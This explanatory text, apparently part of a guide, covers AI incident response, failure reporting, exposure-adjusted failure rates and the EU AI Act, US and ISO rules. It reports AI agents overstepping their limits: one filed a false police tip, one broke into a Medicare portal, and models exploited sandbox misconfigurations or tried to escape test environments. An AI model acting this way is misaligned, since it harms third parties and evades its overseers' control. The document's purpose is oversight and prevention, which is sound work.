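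Not every alarm needs all seven steps. Pan and colleagues suggest a response that escalates with the risk, starting with extra logging, then pausing, asking a person, blocking the action and finally isolating the whole system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic response used in tests. A classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the time to contain is close to zero for the attempts it recognises.

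### Two delays in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 drew complaints, mainly about how long the developers took to report them. Both happened during internal work rather than in a product on sale, but the models acted on other people's real websites.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the site's form to say it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been labelled as spam and never sent to an investigator. Landymore's *Police Furious After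 an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports their complaint that nobody had told them for months.

The Australian case was more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. An OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

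| | Philadelphia police site | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts | 18 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| The developer knows | By 7 October | By 12 August |
| The developer tells those affected | 7 October | 10 September |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

Anthropic calls the impact of its cases minimal. That is fair for the false tip, but the police site's spam screening, which Anthropic did not control, stopped it. Without that screening, a detective could have followed the tip for weeks. Someone reading a daily list of the forms the model had submitted would probably have noticed one sent to a police site.

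OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia. The first delay is easier to understand, since the breach came to light in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The second did more to prolong the danger, because only Services Australia could repair its server. Until it did, anyone else who found the same flaw could use it, so informing the victim is part of containment in a case like this.

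Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, relays OpenAI's explanation for the delay, which was that it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. That reason has some merit, because early findings are often wrong, but a short message naming the page and the flaw would have been enough for the agency to start work, and the details could have followed. OpenAI now says that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Australia's prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

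The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had used the public inbox even though it knew that its own agent had exploited the flaw. A phone call to the agency's head of security might have saved several days.

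### The corrective-action loop

Reliability engineers use a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS) to make sure each incident leads to a change. Someone reports the failure in a standard form, an analyst looks for its cause, and the organisation makes a repair. It then compares the failure rates before and after the repair, and keeps the report open until the comparison shows that the repair worked.

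Near misses should be reported too. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over records of recent tests, it found several misconfigured sandboxes (sealed test environments) that models had made use of, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system. Reading reports together can also reveal a shared cause. The Next Web notes that all four cases in which Claude models reached the open internet came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the simulation to the internet. An analyst who saw only one of these reports might have blamed the model and missed the problem with the partner's set-up.

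Some repairs remove a failure, while others only make it less likely. After its October report, Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A model without web access can't send a false tip, but evaluators will also learn less about how it behaves on real sites. Anthropic is also changing its training, and can only know whether that helps by measuring the effect.

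Suppose the shop finds 12 false refunds in 6,000 requests, makes a repair, and then finds three in the next 3,000. The observed rate has halved, from 2 per 1,000 to 1. But if the true rate were still 2 per 1,000, the shop would get three or fewer about 15% of the time by luck. If the lower rate continued for another 3,000 requests, the chance of a total that low would drop to about 5%, so the shop should leave the report open until it has checked those requests too.

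### Why a count needs a measure of exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, such as miles driven, tool calls or refund requests. Pan and colleagues use records of self-driving cars tested on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019 to show why exposure matters. The records list disengagements, which are exits from self-driving mode, not crashes.

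| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2%, could be chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1%, could be chance |

By count, Waymo has the worst record, with almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox. By rate it has the best, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000. The last column comes from a simple model:

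expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × starting rate × gᵗ

Here *t* is the number of months since the start, and *g* is the factor by which the rate changes each month. For Cruise, *g* is 0.93, a fall of 7% a month. Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling slightly, but its monthly figures varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change, and they advise continuing to monitor the rate rather than claiming progress.

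Even the rates don't prove that Waymo's cars were the safest, because routes differ in difficulty and a disengagement count leaves out dangerous driving when nobody takes over. The shop would make a similar mistake if it counted only the errors that employees corrected.

An incident rate can vary greatly depending on which runs are counted. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got internet access, or about one in 47,000. Dividing the four cases known later by the 481 million transcripts scanned would give about one in 120 million. The first rate is more informative about this failure because it excludes runs in which the model had no way to reach the internet.

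### What should reopen the failure analysis

Organisations should review the failure list after any change that calls for retesting, such as a new model or tool, and after some changes that developers would not call updates. For example, if the shop raises its refund limit from £50 to £200, the software works as before, but a thief can gain four times as much, so attacks become more likely and more costly. New kinds of customer, new data sources and a sharp rise in traffic are also good reasons to review the rows they affect.

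The assistant can change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it. The provider may replace the model, or the assistant may store something that alters how it treats later customers. For systems that revise themselves, Pan and colleagues advise giving each lasting change a version number and testing it like any other repair. Published attacks and incidents at similar businesses also matter, as does the failure of a safeguard, even if another one prevented the harm.

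### Reports from outside and incident databases

Outsiders often notice a failure first, as Telegram users did with the flaw in Meta's assistant. The shop needs a contact address that customers and security researchers can find, and someone with the authority to stop refunds who reads the messages, including at weekends. A daily check would be slow for a system that could be paying a false refund every two minutes. People should also be able to report a problem with the assistant without using it. A manager can test the reporting channel by sending a made-up report on a Saturday night and timing the reply.

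Public incident databases collect accounts from many organisations. Pan and colleagues discuss one, the Agent Incident Registry, which links each case to its sources. They consider it useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating failure rates, because it does not record exposure. They also mention a case in which Deloitte Australia gave the government a report containing nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. A consultancy that uses AI to draft reports could learn from this case and add both failure modes to its list.

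So far, people have learned much more from such collections about what can go wrong than about how often it does or which safeguards work. Published accounts also tend to leave out details that another organisation would need. Anthropic's October report does not name the organisations whose sites Claude acted on, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding these details is reasonable, but the shorter descriptions that result make the cases harder to learn from. Pan and colleagues want a shared collection that records each failure together with the amount of use, software versions, tools and permissions. Companies usually keep such data to themselves, so for now the shop's own log is the best evidence it has of its failure rate.

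## What do laws and standards require, and what do organisations do?

An online shop that ranks its assistant's failure modes and tests the assistant by attacking it is doing more than most laws require. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only from companies that make the most capable general-purpose models (those, such as GPT or Gemini, that can do many kinds of task). Most other rules call for risk management in general terms, and many are voluntary or do not apply yet.

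### The dates in the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam marking among these, so the law would cover the employer, lender and college that applicants try to game. An assistant that handles returns is not on the list.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that a company following a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality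 management.

The dates below come from the amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and from *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes; the EU AI Office's enforcement powers |
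| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Cooley notes that the Act also covers systems whose outputs people use in the EU. A British shop whose assistant serves customers in Ireland therefore probably has to tell them that the assistant is a machine and give its staff some training, but neither duty involves working out how the assistant could fail.

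### What the high-risk rules will require

From December 2027, the European Commission's *Article 9* will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks of intended use, evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and include what it learns from monitoring after launch. It must reduce the risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable.

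The article is unclear about whether a provider must reduce the risks of misuse. One paragraph requires measures against the risks of intended use and does not mention misuse, but a later one requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated, which would include those of misuse. Reading the article to cover misuse is safer for a provider and fits the article's purpose better, since there would be little point in evaluating misuse and then ignoring it.

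The provider must also test the system before launch, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The article does not mention adversarial testing, but a provider would probably need it to show compliance with the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires resistance to attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to mislead the model.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The provisions require an "appropriate" level of robustness but don't give a number, so providers, standards bodies and eventually courts will have to decide whether an attack success rate of 1% is low enough.

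Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties than providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system, and monitor it. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They do not have to list the ways the system could fail or test it by attacking it.

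A deployer can take on a provider's longer list of duties without meaning to. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the rules on when this happens. For example, an employer becomes the provider if it buys a general office assistant and sets it to rank job applicants, because this turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendment then obliges the original supplier to tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give it access for testing. But the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties and without this help from the supplier.

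### Reporting serious incidents

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out how quickly the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities. The general limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it. This falls to ten days for a death, and to two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, so it could not justify a delay as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, by wanting to finish its investigation. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

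The reporting duty probably doesn't cover any system yet. It formally applies from August 2026, and the amendment did not change that date, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

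### A ban that turns on foreseeable misuse

A new rule in the AI Act already makes some firms anticipate misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers apps sold for that purpose. It also covers a general system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

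This describes the photo-editing firm whose customers might include a pupil with a classmate's picture. The firm cannot defend itself by saying that it meant the service for holiday photos. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The safeguards must work "reliably", and a firm would struggle to show that they do if it had never tried to get round them, although the Act does not require it to try. Cooley notes that systems already on sale get no exemption.

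The rule for deployers is much narrower, since a deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making such images. If the photo firm sold its software to a school, the school would not break the ban merely because a pupil misused the software.

### What binds the makers of general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, have had stricter duties since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce such risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also keep records for the AI Office and report to it without undue delay (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

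This duty covers only the model. The maker can test in general whether the model helps with weapons or follows planted commands, but it can't test whether a particular shop's payment software checks for a warehouse scan.

A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider following the Code must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. Each needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for these models.

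### The United States

No US federal law requires organisations in general to analyse or test the AI systems they use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A companion document from 2024, the Generative AI Profile, describes 12 risks and suggests actions for each, including adversarial testing.

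A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not apply to businesses that only pay to use another company's model.

A Texas law that took effect on the same day does cover deployers, but it mainly forbids developing or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging self-harm. It also gives organisations a reason to test, because a company accused of a violation has a defence if it found the problem through its own tests, including adversarial ones, and has fixed it. Following the NIST profile can also support a defence. This seems sensible, because companies might otherwise fear that looking for failures would create evidence against them.

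### Management standards and medical devices

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI work, requires an organisation to assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The certificate is evidence that a process exists, but that process could still fail to catch an ordinary fault such as a missing address check. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing a system's effects on people and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse.

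Makers of medical devices have worked under stricter expectations for much longer. Under ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, the manufacturer must list hazards in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, estimate each risk, reduce it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer considers safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings to users. Article 9 of the AI Act uses almost the same order. The manufacturer must also keep collecting information after sale and reopen the analysis when it learns something new. The standard is voluntary, but regulators in Europe and the United States recognise it, so a manufacturer that ignored it would have to prove safety in some other way.

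ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, was written more for accidents and honest mistakes than for attacks. A later US law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses, and FDA guidance recommends penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial testing |
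|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Required by name |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images | Binding | Not named, but hard to show reliable safeguards without it |
| AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Testing required; attacks not named as a method |
| AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Not required |
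| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | Suggested in the profile |
| California law on large developers | Binding | Developers must publish their own approach |
| Texas law | Binding | Not required, but can support a defence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Voluntary | Not required by name |
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary, widely expected | Not required by name |

### What surveys of practice can show

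It is hard to find good figures on how many organisations test their AI systems, limit permissions or have a response plan. Many published figures come from companies that sell security products. A well-known example is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), for which IBM paid the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to study 600 organisations. Its most quoted result is that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for AI.

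Only 13% of the 600 organisations had suffered such a breach, so the 97% refers to about 78 of them. Judging whether missing controls contributed would require knowing how many of the others also lacked them. The report also found that 63% of the organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. This figure is more useful, but every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of data breach, so they may be worse prepared than most. The figures support only the conclusion that weak permissions were common among the 13%.

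### What companies had told their investors

Company filings are another source of evidence besides questionnaires. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with AI incidents recorded in public databases.

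The researchers began with 9,001 incidents since 2016 and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had submitted filings both before and after the incident. The researchers then looked for the incident's type of risk in those filings.

| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
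| Disclosed only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never disclosed | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure varied with the kind of harm. Companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and security weaknesses), compared with 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%.

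The share of system failures that were never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For harms to society, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

Disclosure also varied with the company's role. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Part of this gap may be due to particular companies such as Tesla, which makes the driver-assistance software in its cars and had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 93% of its incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may also rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI.

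### Why disclosure is a weak measure of analysis

A company may have studied a risk carefully but left it out of its filing because it was too small to matter to investors. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, but this may reflect the company's size more than ignorance of what its systems do. Annual reports do not normally include detailed risk analyses, such as a list of every way a warehouse robot could injure someone.

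The opposite error is at least as likely, because a lawyer can add a sentence about AI without anybody having examined a system. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, much faster than most organisations could build a serious testing programme. Almost half of the study's valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

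In a January 2026 filing, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Three months later, its support assistant began sending password links to strangers. The warning was accurate, but it does not show that anyone had tested whether the assistant would send a link to the wrong address.

Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise the warning in its filings to refer to what had happened, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It provides good evidence of what companies tell investors, but what their engineers have thought about can only be inferred indirectly.

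### Who pays for a failure?

The pattern in the filings makes sense if companies pay most attention to harm that costs them money. The same motive affects how much they test. An organisation that considers only its own finances will test if

cost of testing and delay < fall in the chance of failure × harm × share of the harm it pays for

Suppose a month of testing costs the photo-editing firm £20,000 and cuts the chance of a failure that does £1 million of harm from 5% to 1%. The testing prevents £40,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing for society. But if the firm would pay for only 30% of the harm, testing saves it an expected £12,000, which is less than it spends. The firm gains from testing only if it would pay for more than half of the harm.

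Fraud shows that companies are less likely to disclose a risk when they bear little of the loss. In most of the fraud incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, someone outside the company had misused its system, for instance to run fake advertisements on Facebook. The victims lost the money, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Companies had never disclosed the risk type for 42% of these incidents, a higher share than for system failures.

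Fines can make a company bear more of the cost of a failure. For banned practices, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Court rulings such as the one against Air Canada have the same effect on a smaller scale. Both work only if somebody detects the failure and can trace it to the company.

Launch deadlines discourage precautions, because a delay is sure to cost money this month while a failure may never happen. The AI Act adds to this pressure by exempting high-risk systems that are already on the market when its rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. Cooley explains that a supplier can keep selling new units of the same model. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but it also rewards them for launching before December 2027 and then putting off significant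 redesigns, including those that would make the system safer.

Testers inside a company also want its system to launch, and an outside firm may fear losing its next contract if it reports too many problems. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by separating responsibility for managing a risk from responsibility for checking how well it is managed. A small company can't afford a separate department for these checks, but its testers can send their report directly to the directors, before the person in charge of the launch can edit it.

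### Buying a model you cannot see inside

The shop's other difficulty is that it and the model's provider each know only part of the system. The shop cannot see which attacks succeeded in the provider's tests. For a high-risk system, the AI Act will make one organisation responsible for the whole and require its suppliers to agree in writing what information and access they will give. For an ordinary assistant, the Act gives nobody a specific duty to analyse the combined system.

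A contract can fill some of the gap. The shop can ask for the known failure modes, recent test results with the number of attempts, notice before any change of model, and permission to attack its own copy of the system. A large bank may get all four. A shop with ten employees will probably have to accept standard terms, so it can best use the list to compare which suppliers already publish this information.

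The shop can also focus on the refund limit, the 24-hour hold and the list of records the assistant can open. It controls all three and can test them without the supplier's help or any knowledge of how the model was trained.
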